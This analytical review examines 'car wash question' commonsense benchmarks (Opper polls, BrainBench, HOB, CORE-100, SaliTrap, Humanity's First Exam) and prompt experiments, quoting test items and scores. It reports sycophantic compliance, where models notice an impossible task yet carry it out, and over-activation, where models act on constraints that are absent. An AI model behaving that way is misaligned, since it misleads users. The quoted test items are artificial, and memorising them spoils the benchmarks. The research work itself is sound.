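If a reply states that the car has to be at the car wash, the model has evidently recognised the problem, but a model can recognise a problem without acting on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the problem and went ahead anyway in 33.2% of the tasks, more than twice as often as it recognised the problem and declined.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question with a distance of 100 metres. In one set of 20 trials, the model was given the long instructions of an interview-coaching product. Six replies recommended driving and seven mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two did both. If the two were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 20 × 0.30 × 0.35, or 2.1 replies.

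Twenty trials are too few to show that the two were unrelated, and the scoring looked for set phrases, so it could have missed unusual wording. The instructions also pushed the model to give its conclusion first. One reply began with a short answer of "Walk" and then correctly explained why the car was needed. The short reason-first prompt produced "drive" in all 20 trials, and every reply mentioned the car. The written reason can therefore be a good sign of what decided the answer, but not when the answer comes first. It is unclear which order Opper's replies followed.

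Jo distinguishes reasoning that derives an answer from reasoning that argues for one already chosen. In one of Jo's examples, the reasoning of the small model Qwen3-8B covered walking speed, weather and effort, then briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash. The model recommended walking without ever settling where the car was.

Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for the same gap inside two open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell questions with the constraint from questions without it. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but its output was only weakly related to which answer the model favored. They conclude that the models encode the constraint but often fail to use it. The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two versions of a question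 also differ in wording, and the probe might be detecting only that difference.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the models' preferences. They recorded each model's internal activity on a prompt that stated the constraint, then copied that activity into the model while it processed a version that left the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590. Copying the activity had only a small effect when the constraint didn't apply, whereas it should have had a strong effect there too if the activity simply carried the constraint-respecting answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying had almost no effect in either case. They copied activity at only one layer of each model, so another layer might have worked.

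### What Opper's five perfect scores can show

Opper never asked a version without the constraint, so its results estimate p_A on one question and give no information about p_R. They still limit a model's possible paired accuracy on the car wash and gift card questions. If the model answers "drive" to the car wash question with probability a, its paired accuracy must lie between a/2, if it always answers "drive" to the gift card question, and (1 + a)/2, if it never does.

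| Score in Opper's ten-run test | Possible paired accuracy, taking the score at face value |
|---|---|
| 10/10 | 50% to 100% |
| 7/10 (GPT-5) | 35% to 85% |
| 0/10 | 0% to 50% |

The wrong answers are therefore stronger evidence than the right ones. A model that never advises driving to wash the car can't score better than chance on the pair of questions, however it answers the one about the gift card. But GPT-5, which made three errors, could still be better at telling the two questions apart than a model with a perfect score.

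The five perfect scores show that these models can resist the distance cue. It is also unlikely that all five recommend driving everywhere, since all seven models in the distance sweeps favoured walking 10 metres for a coffee. A more plausible concern is that some of them lean towards driving whenever a question is about a car wash.

Two of the five models have since been given paired tests on other questions. Claude Opus 4.6 over-activated in 18% of its answers on CORE-100, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 22% on Li, Krishnan and Padman's earlier set. Both usually changed their answer when the constraint was removed, so a general preference for caution can't explain most of their right answers, though either could still get the gift card question wrong.

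For the other three, the written reasons are the only evidence. In Opper's single run, Grok-4 recommended driving because the car has to get to the car wash, and Gemini 3 Flash said that walking "would not allow the user to complete the task". These are the right reasons, and a model that gives them would probably recommend walking to someone who only needed a gift card from the car wash. It is less clear that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite reasoned about the car, because it mostly argued from convenience, which is an equally good reason to drive there for a gift card.

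Opper could have tested Wunderlich's explanation of the top scores without making more calls, by using five of each model's ten calls for the gift card question.

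## Later models and other questions of the same kind

The car wash question has come up repeatedly on AI Roundtable, the polling product that Opper built after its February test. In the largest poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models recommended walking and 12 driving. The page lists 35 models but shows only 34 answers. The poll is undated, but it ran in April 2026 or later, because it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out that month.

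### Retests of the original wording

The wording was the same as in February, but the models wrote their answers freely instead of choosing between "walk" and "drive".

| Company | "Drive" in the February single run | "Drive" in the later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | 1 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| xAI | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Anthropic | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| Perplexity | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
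| Moonshot | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The share of right answers rose from 21% to 35%, mostly because the list of models changed. The poll left out Meta's and Mistral's models, for example, which had all failed in February. Sixteen of the 34 answers came from newer models that Opper hadn't tested before, and six of those (38%) were right. Six of the 18 older models (33%) were right, so the newer ones did hardly any better.

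Most of the older models repeated their February answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Sonar Pro and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had passed the single run and passed again. Grok 4 switched to "walk" despite scoring 10/10 in the ten-run test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched from "walk" to "drive".

Newer releases from the same company weren't always better. GPT-5 recommended driving, GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 recommended walking, and GPT-5.5 recommended driving again. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended driving, but its successor, Opus 4.7, recommended walking. Opus 4.7 acknowledged that an automatic car wash requires the car but still advised walking to a self-service bay, which requires it too. Opus 4.5 gave a contradictory reason for walking: "If you walk, you can drop off the car". Each model answered only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

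Smaller polls gave different results, sometimes for the same model. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which offered six models fixed options, five chose to drive and only GLM-5 chose to walk. Another six-model Opper poll with the same wording had the same five-to-one result. GPT-5.2 chose to drive in both, although it had answered "walk" in all 11 of its February calls and did so again in the 35-model poll. Even if its true success rate in February was 28%, about the highest that its 0/10 score allows, it would get two right answers in a row only 8% of the time. Something about the smaller polls probably helped it, but it can't be the fixed options alone, because the February test had them too.

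GPT-5.4 has also given both answers. It recommended driving in Opper's six-model debate, while Grok, Claude Sonnet and Kimi argued for walking. In an Opper poll that described the car wash as five minutes away on foot, GPT-5.4 was the only one of four models to recommend walking. Combining these polls into one success rate would mean little, since the wording, options and models all varied.

None of the 34 answers are from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are all newer than the models in the poll. If those models answered "drive", it would be hard to know why, because they could have learned the answer from the internet.

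### Why a famous question loses its value

Once thousands of posts repeat the car wash question and explain the answer, a model trained on those posts can learn that "drive" usually follows. It could then pass without working out where the car has to be. Researchers call this contamination, and it affects any test whose questions and answers become public.

Marina Danilevsky of IBM told the company's magazine that people trying the puzzle at home would find that it no longer fooled the models, because it was on Reddit and had "been learned." This was wrong as a general claim about the models in use that spring, since most models still failed in the 35-model poll. The article is undated but describes the challenge as recent, so it probably appeared before the poll.

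Danilevsky's account of training helps explain why. A model doesn't learn permanently from being corrected in a conversation, so its developer has to train it again. She was discussing a similar puzzle by Phil Nguyen, who makes videos of chatbots failing at odd questions. Nguyen told several assistants about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, which is an ordinary cup turned upside down. They said it was impossible to drink from. When he turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT concluded that it must be reversible.

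The question went viral in February, so it can only have affected models whose training continued after that. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which both failed in the later poll, are years too old to have been affected. Opus 4.7 came out two months after the question spread, but developers stop collecting most of their training data some time before a release, so its training data may not include the answer either.

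Models that search the web can find information about the test without new training. In February, Perplexity's Sonar Pro defended driving with arguments about food and energy. In the later poll, it correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash. It also identified the question as the "car wash test", described it as a reasoning benchmark and cited web pages about it. In another Opper poll, one answer supported driving by pointing out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 "pass the test".

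Looking up the answer helps a user who wants to wash their car, but Sonar Pro's improvement isn't evidence that the model would do better on an errand nobody has written about.

Contamination is harder to detect in a model that doesn't cite its sources. Opus 4.6 called the car wash question "a bit of a trick question" in the later poll. It might have seen the puzzle before, but it might also have noticed how odd it is to ask about walking to a car wash, and it was already answering correctly in February. New questions with the same structure are a better test of whether models can handle this kind of problem.

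### New questions about things that have to come along

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) has 100 short questions in 20 categories. The category closest to the car wash test, "implicit physical constraint", has five questions. In one, the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. In another, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail.

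Other categories involve different oversights. One question is whether to google troubleshooting steps for a broken internet connection or call the provider. Another is whether somebody with a dead car battery should drive to the parts store.

Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models without a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, with 80.3% of its answers right, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, with 39.7% each. The two hardest categories were implicit physical constraint and questions about observing something from a place where it can't be seen. The models averaged 40% on each.

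The two old models got every answer in the physical constraint category wrong, which lowered the average to 40%. The other six must have averaged about 53%. The best of them, Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, got 73%.

These category scores are based on few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question but gives each model's total out of 300, which means three runs of 100 questions. If so, each model gave 15 answers per category, and a score of 73% means 11 were correct. The overall scores are more precise, but they depend on Tang's choice of categories, which came largely from failures that people had already reported, including Opper's test.

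Tang also describes the questions as trivially easy for people but didn't test any people on them. In Opper's poll, 28.5% of respondents chose "walk", which is a reason to be careful about that claim.

On BrainBench, the models did best, at 95%, on questions about exponential growth, such as how fast a patch of lily pads covers a pond. Tang suspects that they saw many classic examples of these in training, which may have helped. People often find such puzzles harder than a question about returning a rental car, so the categories that are easy for models aren't necessarily easy for people.

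Li and colleagues covered more situations with HOB, their set of 500 prompts. They combined four kinds of misleading cue with the five types of hidden constraint that they later used in CORE-100. The cues are that an option is close, quick or cheap, or that its name seems to match the need. Of the 20 possible combinations, 15 produced natural everyday questions.

The set has 142 basic questions in which a hidden constraint applies and 141 rewrites that remove it. Another 90 prompts make the cue stronger or weaker, 97 make the constraint more or less explicit, and 30 are controls in which the cue and the constraint don't conflict. Li and colleagues gave each prompt to 14 models ten times, let them answer freely, and had the language model Qwen3-32B grade the replies. Two people checked 300 of the grades and agreed with 89.7% of them.

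On average, the models answered 84.2% of the 142 basic questions correctly, with scores ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. These results are much better than Opper's, but accuracy was only 61.5% on presence constraints, compared with 82% to 93% on the other four types of constraint.

Even strong models had trouble with presence constraints, the type in the car wash question. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 got about 60% of these questions right, and Llama 4 Scout only 29%. Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. The car wash question's cue, closeness, was also the most misleading of the four, with 74% accuracy compared with 83% to 91% for the others.

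The results for the rewrites without the constraint are less informative, because the judge was given the original constraint, which makes its grades unreliable here. Average accuracy on these rewrites was 73.9%, which would otherwise suggest that models are often too cautious. Some of the prompts that make the constraint explicit are also flawed, because they change the question. In the explicit version of the car wash prompt, the question is how to get the car there, which nearly gives the answer away.

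The results for presence constraints are fairly consistent across the three sets of new questions. Tang's six newer models averaged about 53%, the 14 models on HOB averaged 61.5%, and the ten on CORE-100 averaged 73%. The exact order means little because the questions differed and the groups of models only partly overlapped. But all three averages are far above the 20% in Opper's ten-run test. Opper tested many small and old models, which explains some of the gap. The car wash question is probably also harder than most questions of its type, which would help explain why it went viral and the rental car question didn't.

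### Tasks that can't be done at all

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, includes a set of 1,145 impossible tasks called SaliTrap. Models scored much lower on these. In one task, a user plans to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand with an ordinary funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms and paying 8 yuan per trip, and wants to know the number of trips and the total cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel.

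The tasks have four kinds of flaw. In some, the tool lacks a property that the job requires, as with the funnel. In others, the surroundings stop the tool from working, such as a compass in a strong magnetic field. Some plans would require changing the past, such as studying to improve an exam result that has already been published. The rest rely on something that isn't valid under the rules, such as paying with amusement park tokens at a supermarket.

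A language model read each reply and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | What happens in the reply |
|---|---|
| Strict Pass | It identifies the problem early and doesn't carry out the task |
| Sycophantic Compliance | It identifies the problem early but carries out the task anyway |
| CoT Hijacked | It starts on the task and identifies the problem only later |
| Hard Fail | It carries out the task and never mentions the problem |
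| Refusal | It declines without showing why the task is impossible |

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Only a Strict Pass counts as success. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Strict Pass rate, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest, at 8.8%.

The labels make it possible to separate models that miss the problem from models that notice it and carry on. The team's measure for this is

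Sycophantic Compliance / (Sycophantic Compliance + CoT Hijacked).

For the Chinese model GLM-5.1, this is 86.2%, which the team describes as how often the model complies after recognising the trap. That overstates the rate, because the formula leaves out replies that recognised the trap and declined. Adding these replies, the Strict Passes, to the denominator gives the percentage of trap-recognising replies that went on to comply early.

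GLM-5.1 complied after noticing the problem in 44.0% of all tasks, so the formula implies that it noticed late in about 7.0%. It passed another 27.1%, so it noticed the problem in about 78.1% of tasks overall. It complied in 56% of those (44.0 / 78.1). The same calculation gives these results for four other models.

| Model | Passed | Noticed the problem at some point | Complied, as a share of those that noticed |
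|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 80% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 77% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 78% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 57% | 58% |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2 noticed the problem almost as often as Opus 4.7 but scored about half as well, mainly because they went ahead with the task anyway. Much of their failure comes from how they respond to a user's request rather than from a lack of common sense.

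Going ahead isn't always unhelpful, either. A reply might explain that the funnel will leak, suggest a bucket, and work out that the job would take 38 trips at 8 kilograms each. The user could act on that, but SaliTrap would probably count it as a failure, the same label it gives a much worse reply that mentions the leak in passing and then plans a day of carrying sand by funnel.

The team also tested whether the models knew the relevant facts. They took the replies labelled Sycophantic Compliance from four models and asked again in three ways: hinting that the task might be impossible, warning outright that it was a trap, and dropping the task to ask only whether the impossible step was feasible. With the task dropped, 90% to 97% of the replies became Strict Passes. The outright warning did about as well. The hint worked for 99% of GLM-5.1's replies but only 60% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

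The team concludes that models have the knowledge but the details of the task keep them from using it. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because in every reply it used, the model had already identified the problem. Repeating the test on the Hard Fails, where the model had never mentioned the problem, would have been more informative. The experiment also never asked the bare question about a feasible step, so a model that called every step impossible would have scored 100%. The conclusion may still be right, since leading models probably know that funnels leak.

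Irrelevant numbers seem to make the tasks harder. The average task contains six, and models passed less often on tasks with more of them, for all four kinds of flaw. But the team compared different tasks instead of adding numbers to the same task, and tasks with many numbers may also be longer or more complicated. This evidence is therefore less convincing than Li and colleagues' sweeps, which changed only the distance.

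SaliTrap's low scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the team selected tasks that models failed. One of four strong models attempted each candidate task. If it spotted the flaw, another model rewrote the task to hide the flaw better, and the new version went through the same process. If it failed, the team kept the task only if most of five further attempts also failed. The team says its purpose was to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

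The team used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this selection and later scored them along with eight other models. Their use in the selection probably lowered their scores relative to the others, which makes it more impressive that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still came first and second.

The ranking also depends on the kind of flaw, so the model with the higher overall score isn't always the better choice for a particular kind of problem. GPT-5.5 passed 52.8% of the tasks where a tool lacks a necessary property, compared with 30.3% for Opus 4.7, which did better on the other three kinds. These tasks are a bit like the car wash question because the user never mentions the missing requirement, such as that the funnel must hold sand or that the car must be at the car wash. GPT-5.5 also recommended driving in the 35-model poll, while Opus 4.7 did not, but one answer from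 each model is too little to establish a connection.

BrainBench suggests that the low scores on the original tasks are not due to the tasks being in Chinese. When Tang translated BrainBench's questions into Chinese, average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, and Opus 4.6 without extended thinking improved from 77.3% to 83.3%.

### Humanity's First Exam

The newest of these benchmarks has the highest scores. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

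The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But Kelly and colleagues at Google mainly wanted to know whether models could do this every time. They arranged the prompts in families of four, each with an original and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the strictest standard, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated tries and all the variations.

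The top five models averaged 85.8% on this standard, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest scorer. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that none of Google's own models came first. One weaker model scored only 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every family at least some of the time.

Repetition alone can roughly explain a drop from about 97% to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Opper's test also used repetition, running one question ten times.

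Humanity's First Exam is only slightly relevant to the car wash question, however, because just 16 of its 544 prompts are about commonsense and physical reasoning. A model could get all 16 wrong and still score 97%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results mainly show that models still have trouble with details in pictures.

To limit contamination, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, starting from failures that people had shared on social media, and have published only about a fifth of the final set. The unpublished questions should therefore remain useful as tests for longer than a question anyone can copy.

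SimpleBench, an older set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, is more like the car wash test because it includes trick questions and puzzles about space and time. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable got 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people beat every model, presumably because a newer model scored higher than they did. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but the best models now seem to be about as good as people on this set.

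### Why the scores differ so much

The scores differ partly because the benchmarks tested different models. BrainBench's average includes GPT-4o, released in 2024, while Humanity's First Exam includes models from late 2026. But the same model can also get very different scores.

| Test | What counts as right | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-100, constraint applies | Picking the right one of two options | 91.6% | 100% |
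| BrainBench | Reaching the right conclusion in a free answer | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| SaliTrap | Identifying the flaw early and not doing the task | 41.2% | 44.5% |

The standard for a right answer gets stricter from the top of the table to the bottom. CORE-100 always includes a sensible option, and a model can still pick it when unsure between two. SaliTrap offers no sensible option, so a model has to turn down the user's request. Many developers train their assistants to be helpful, which may make turning down a request harder than choosing between walking and driving.

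The way researchers choose questions matters at least as much. Li and colleagues kept a CORE-100 scenario if people agreed on the answer, whether or not models found it difficult. SaliTrap kept a task only if a strong model failed it repeatedly. Humanity's First Exam also required a failure for each of its original prompts, but one error was enough, and five models had four tries each. If every try had a 97% chance of success, at least one of the 20 would still go wrong 46% of the time, since

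1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46.

A prompt that models almost always get right therefore had a good chance of getting into the exam, but almost no chance of getting into SaliTrap. Both benchmarks consist of questions that some model had failed, yet the best single-try scores are 98% on the exam and 54.8% on SaliTrap.

The mix of questions also affects the average score within a single benchmark. HOB's 84.2% average would have been lower if Li and colleagues had included more presence constraints, even with the same models. The 61.5% score on presence constraints is more relevant to whether an assistant will remember to bring the car.

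## Prompts and reasoning settings that change the answer

Chris Hay told IBM's magazine that the models that fail the car wash question are usually small or have "thinking" switched off. Hay said a model is more likely to answer correctly when it can use more tokens on the problem.

### Reasoning mode in Opper's results

Opper's ten-run test only partly supports this.

| Model | Right out of ten | Reasoning mode |
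|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10 | None |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning version | 8 | On |
| GPT-5 | 7 | Probably on |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 | On |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 1 | On |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0 | On |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | Probably off or minimal |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning version | 0 | Off |

The best evidence for Hay's claim that reasoning affects the answer is Grok 4.1 Fast, because Opper tested it with and without reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 show the same pattern, although their reasoning settings are a guess based on how long they took to reply.

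The other models with "thinking" or "reasoning" in their names did badly. Together with Grok, they were right in 11 of 40 calls (28%), not far above the 19% for all the remaining models. Sonar Reasoning Pro spent 12.8 seconds on its single-run reply, longer than any other model except GLM-5. The reply covered food production, carbon footprints and how little the engine would warm up, but not where the car was.

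Size doesn't explain much either. Most of the small models failed, but so did Claude Opus 4.5, a flagship model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is small and has no reasoning mode, yet it got a perfect score.

Opper's single-run file shows some sign of the effect Hay describes across the full list of models. The median response time was 4.9 seconds for right answers and 1.9 seconds for wrong ones. But the models ran on different companies' servers and wrote replies of very different lengths, so the gap can't all be due to reasoning.

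Wunderlich doesn't list which models reasoned under their providers' default settings, which matters most for the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) introduced reasoning as an optional mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a "thinking budget" that developers could set. Opper doesn't mention turning reasoning on, so the Claude models probably answered without it. If so, eight Claude models scored 0/10 without a mode that a careful developer might have turned on for a reasoning question, though Opus 4.6 scored 10/10 without it too.

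### Turning reasoning on for the same model

One user reported in February that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered "drive" with reasoning set to medium. Both models had scored 0/10 in Opper's test. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" in one of the two user reports described earlier and "drive" in the other.

*The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026) made a more systematic comparison. It ran the "dirty" version of the question, with the car wash 100 feet away, once per setting in consumer chat apps. It tested nine of the GPT, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral models both with and without reasoning.

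| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Wrong without reasoning, right with it | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.6 Max-Preview |
| Right both times | Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Wrong both times | GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, Mistral Medium 3.5 |

All four changes were improvements, which supports Hay, but reasoning failed to help four other models. The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests, because the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with reasoning off. The app may have been sending all four menu choices to one model, which would make this one failure rather than four.

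Thinking modes did not always give better answers. For example, an older Mistral model answered correctly in its fast mode in March and incorrectly in its thinking mode. But each mode was run only once, so chance could have produced this reversal, as well as some of the improvements.

The name of a setting isn't a reliable guide to how much a model reasoned. *The Carwash Test* defines "Fast" as a mode that suppresses reasoning to save time, and "Auto" as one in which the software chooses how much reasoning to do. But xAI's Grok 4.3 reasoned for two seconds on Auto and got the question wrong, then for four seconds on Fast and got it right. On Expert it took 23 seconds and was right again. Auto is the app's default, so someone who didn't change the setting would have got the wrong answer.

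Reasoning mode probably helps on the car wash question, and helps some models a lot. It is unknown whether it helps them tell an errand that needs the car from one that doesn't. Li and colleagues ran their paired test only with each provider's default reasoning settings.

### Writing down the task first

A prompt can also make a model write out intermediate steps in its visible reply. Jo used STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a template people learn for job interviews. In the system prompt, Jo told the model to state the situation in the question, what needed to be accomplished, the action that would achieve it and the outcome of that action.

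Jo compared the template with other parts of the prompts used in InterviewMate, Jo's interview-coaching product. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away. Whenever the first reply was wrong or unclear, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| System prompt | "Drive" in the first reply | Corrected after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
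| None | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and personal facts | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and STAR template | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, template and personal facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these and background notes | 20 of 20 | none needed |

The prompt with personal facts described a user named Sarah with a 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway. It produced only six right answers, compared with 17 for the template, which included no facts about the user or the car. A gap that wide would be very unlikely if the two prompts worked equally well (p = 0.001).

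The differences among the last three rows are much less certain. Jo credits the personal facts with 10 percentage points on top of the template and the background notes with another 5, and calls both necessary for perfect reliability. Together, those 15 points amount to three replies out of 20. Even if the prompts worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 20 right answers would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Jo also added the row with 19 right answers about six days after the rest, so the model's service could have changed slightly in between.

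Jo's explanation for the template's success is the Task step. A model that answers directly can go from "100 meters" to "walk" without using the first sentence of the question. With the template, it has to write down a goal before it recommends anything, and everything after that depends partly on the goal it wrote. If t stands for the task sentence, the chance of a right answer is

p(drive) = the sum, over all possible t, of p(t) × p(drive | t).

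In all 17 successful trials, the task sentence was mainly about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash". In the three failures, it was about the person, or about the person and the car together. So in this sample p(drive | t) was 1 for sentences mainly about the car and 0 for the others, and the 85% success rate is just how often the model wrote a sentence mainly about the car.

This account is plausible and fits the trials perfectly. But Jo sorted the sentences after seeing how the replies ended, and a model already likely to recommend driving might also be more likely to mention the car. A stronger test would be to write each kind of task sentence into the reply and let the model continue from there. Jo also never tried the Task step alone. The Result step, where the model describes what the chosen action would lead to, could have exposed some mistakes too.

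The experiment counts against the simplest reading of Hay's remark about tokens. Telling the model to act as an expert adviser made its replies longer and raised the median response time from 4.6 seconds to 7.6, close to the template's 7.9. But the expert prompt produced no right answers and the template produced 17, so the content of the replies mattered far more than their length.

### Why a follow-up question usually worked

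Most of the wrong answers didn't survive Jo's follow-up. Without the template, the model corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases.

This shows that Sonnet 4.5 could work out the answer when prompted to consider the car, but the follow-up question supplies much of the reasoning. It repeats the goal, puts it next to the advice to walk and implies that the two conflict. A user who could ask it would already know the answer. Jo acknowledges that the question is leading and that "Are you sure?" would have been a better test of self-correction.

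With the template, the model corrected only two of its four wrong answers. Jo suggests that a wrong answer is harder to correct when it concludes a structured argument, because the model continues from text that includes that argument. That could be right, and it would be a drawback of such templates. But four replies are very little evidence, and the errors in the trials that failed despite the template may have been unusually hard to correct anyway.

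Other models' arguments can have the same effect as a leading question. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models answered a slightly garbled version of the question, read one another's arguments and answered again. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to drive, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 chose to walk. In the second round, all six chose to drive.

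The summary on the page mostly credits a remark by Opus 4.6, that someone who walks to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. Grok also singled out Opus, while Sonnet credited all three models that had been right and Kimi named none. Since all three made much the same point, we can't tell whether one remark would have been enough.

None of the three models that started with "drive" switched after reading the arguments for walking, so the models weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. But this was one debate with an even split, so it doesn't show what would happen if most of the participants were wrong, as most of the models were in Opper's February test.

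### The same template inside a long prompt

Jo's first prompt was about ten lines long, and most of it was the template. Commercial products often use far longer prompts, so Jo repeated the test with the one InterviewMate was using, which had more than 60 lines and included the same four steps. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, again at 100 metres.

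| System prompt | "Drive" |
|---|---|
| Short prompt with the template | 100 of 100 |
| Product prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Product prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo attributes the error mainly to the order of the answer. The product prompt includes the instruction "Lead with specifics", which Jo thinks makes the model state a conclusion before working through the steps. After the model has written "walk", the steps come too late to change that answer, and the model may use them to defend it. The reply mentioned earlier that opened with "Walk" came from a separate manual test and ended by recommending driving.

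That reply illustrates how the order can matter, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The product prompt also included instructions to play a candidate in a job interview, detailed rules about quoting numbers and a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Jo also blames an instruction to put the point first, but it doesn't appear in the version of the prompt printed with the study. Jo would have had to remove the instructions one at a time to find out which one caused the problem.

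The two product prompts differed only in the imaginary candidate's work history, yet one got six right answers and the other none. If this isn't chance (p = 0.02), details unrelated to cars can change the answer. One comparison in *The Carwash Test, Part II* suggests something similar. In a single run in each app with reasoning off, GPT-5.2 recommended walking in ChatGPT but driving in Microsoft's Copilot, where the prompt also told it to ignore outside documents and use only its own reasoning.

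Jo didn't run a bare baseline on Sonnet 4.6, so the 100 right answers show that the short prompt works well with this model, but not how much the template contributed. Without help, Sonnet 4.6 isn't always right, since it started the debate by arguing for walking, but its unaided success rate under Jo's settings could have been anything from very low to quite high. The missing baseline also makes it unclear why Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% and the older model 85%. Sonnet 4.6 may follow the template better, or it may need it less. Reasoning mode wasn't responsible, because setting the temperature turned it off.

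Both studies are small and use one question and models from one company. Jo was also testing Jo's own product, which would be a bigger worry if the results had been flattering. The follow-up withdraws the suggestion that the first study validated InterviewMate's design, and reports that the "drive" answer that prompted the investigation probably had little to do with the template.

### Prompts under paired scoring

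Like Opper, Jo never asked a version of the question in which walking was right. Li and colleagues found that prompts that seem to help on one kind of question can fail to help, or even make answers worse, when the test also includes the other kind.

Three short instructions were tested separately in front of the CORE-100 questions: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for achieving the goal, and break the goal down into steps or resources. Testing each instruction on four models gave 12 comparisons, which measured the change in selectivity, p_A − p_R.

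Only one of the 12 changes was a statistically reliable improvement. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from an already high 0.843. Six of the changes were negative. Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

A fourth instruction, tested separately because it came close to revealing the test's purpose, was to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable and check whether the answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the constraint applied fell by only 0.003. But the model acted on absent constraints much more often, with p_R rising by 0.308, so its selectivity fell by 0.311. The prompt would have seemed harmless in an evaluation that used only questions like the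 car wash one, where the constraint applies.

GPT-5.4's results are the hardest to reconcile with Jo's. Listing the necessary conditions seems very similar to stating the task, and GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve on presence constraints, which accounted for nearly all its misses. If the instruction had fixed those misses, p_A would have risen by about 0.08, but it rose by only 0.004, while over-activation rose by 0.049.

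The test's format may partly explain why the two studies disagree. CORE-100 replies had to put the chosen letter on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason before replying would have to answer first and list the conditions afterwards. Jo thinks that order ruins the template. DeepSeek R1 does reason before replying, so it could follow the template's instructions before choosing a letter, and it had both the one reliable gain and by far the largest loss. This explanation is a guess, which could be tested by asking for the letter on the last line.

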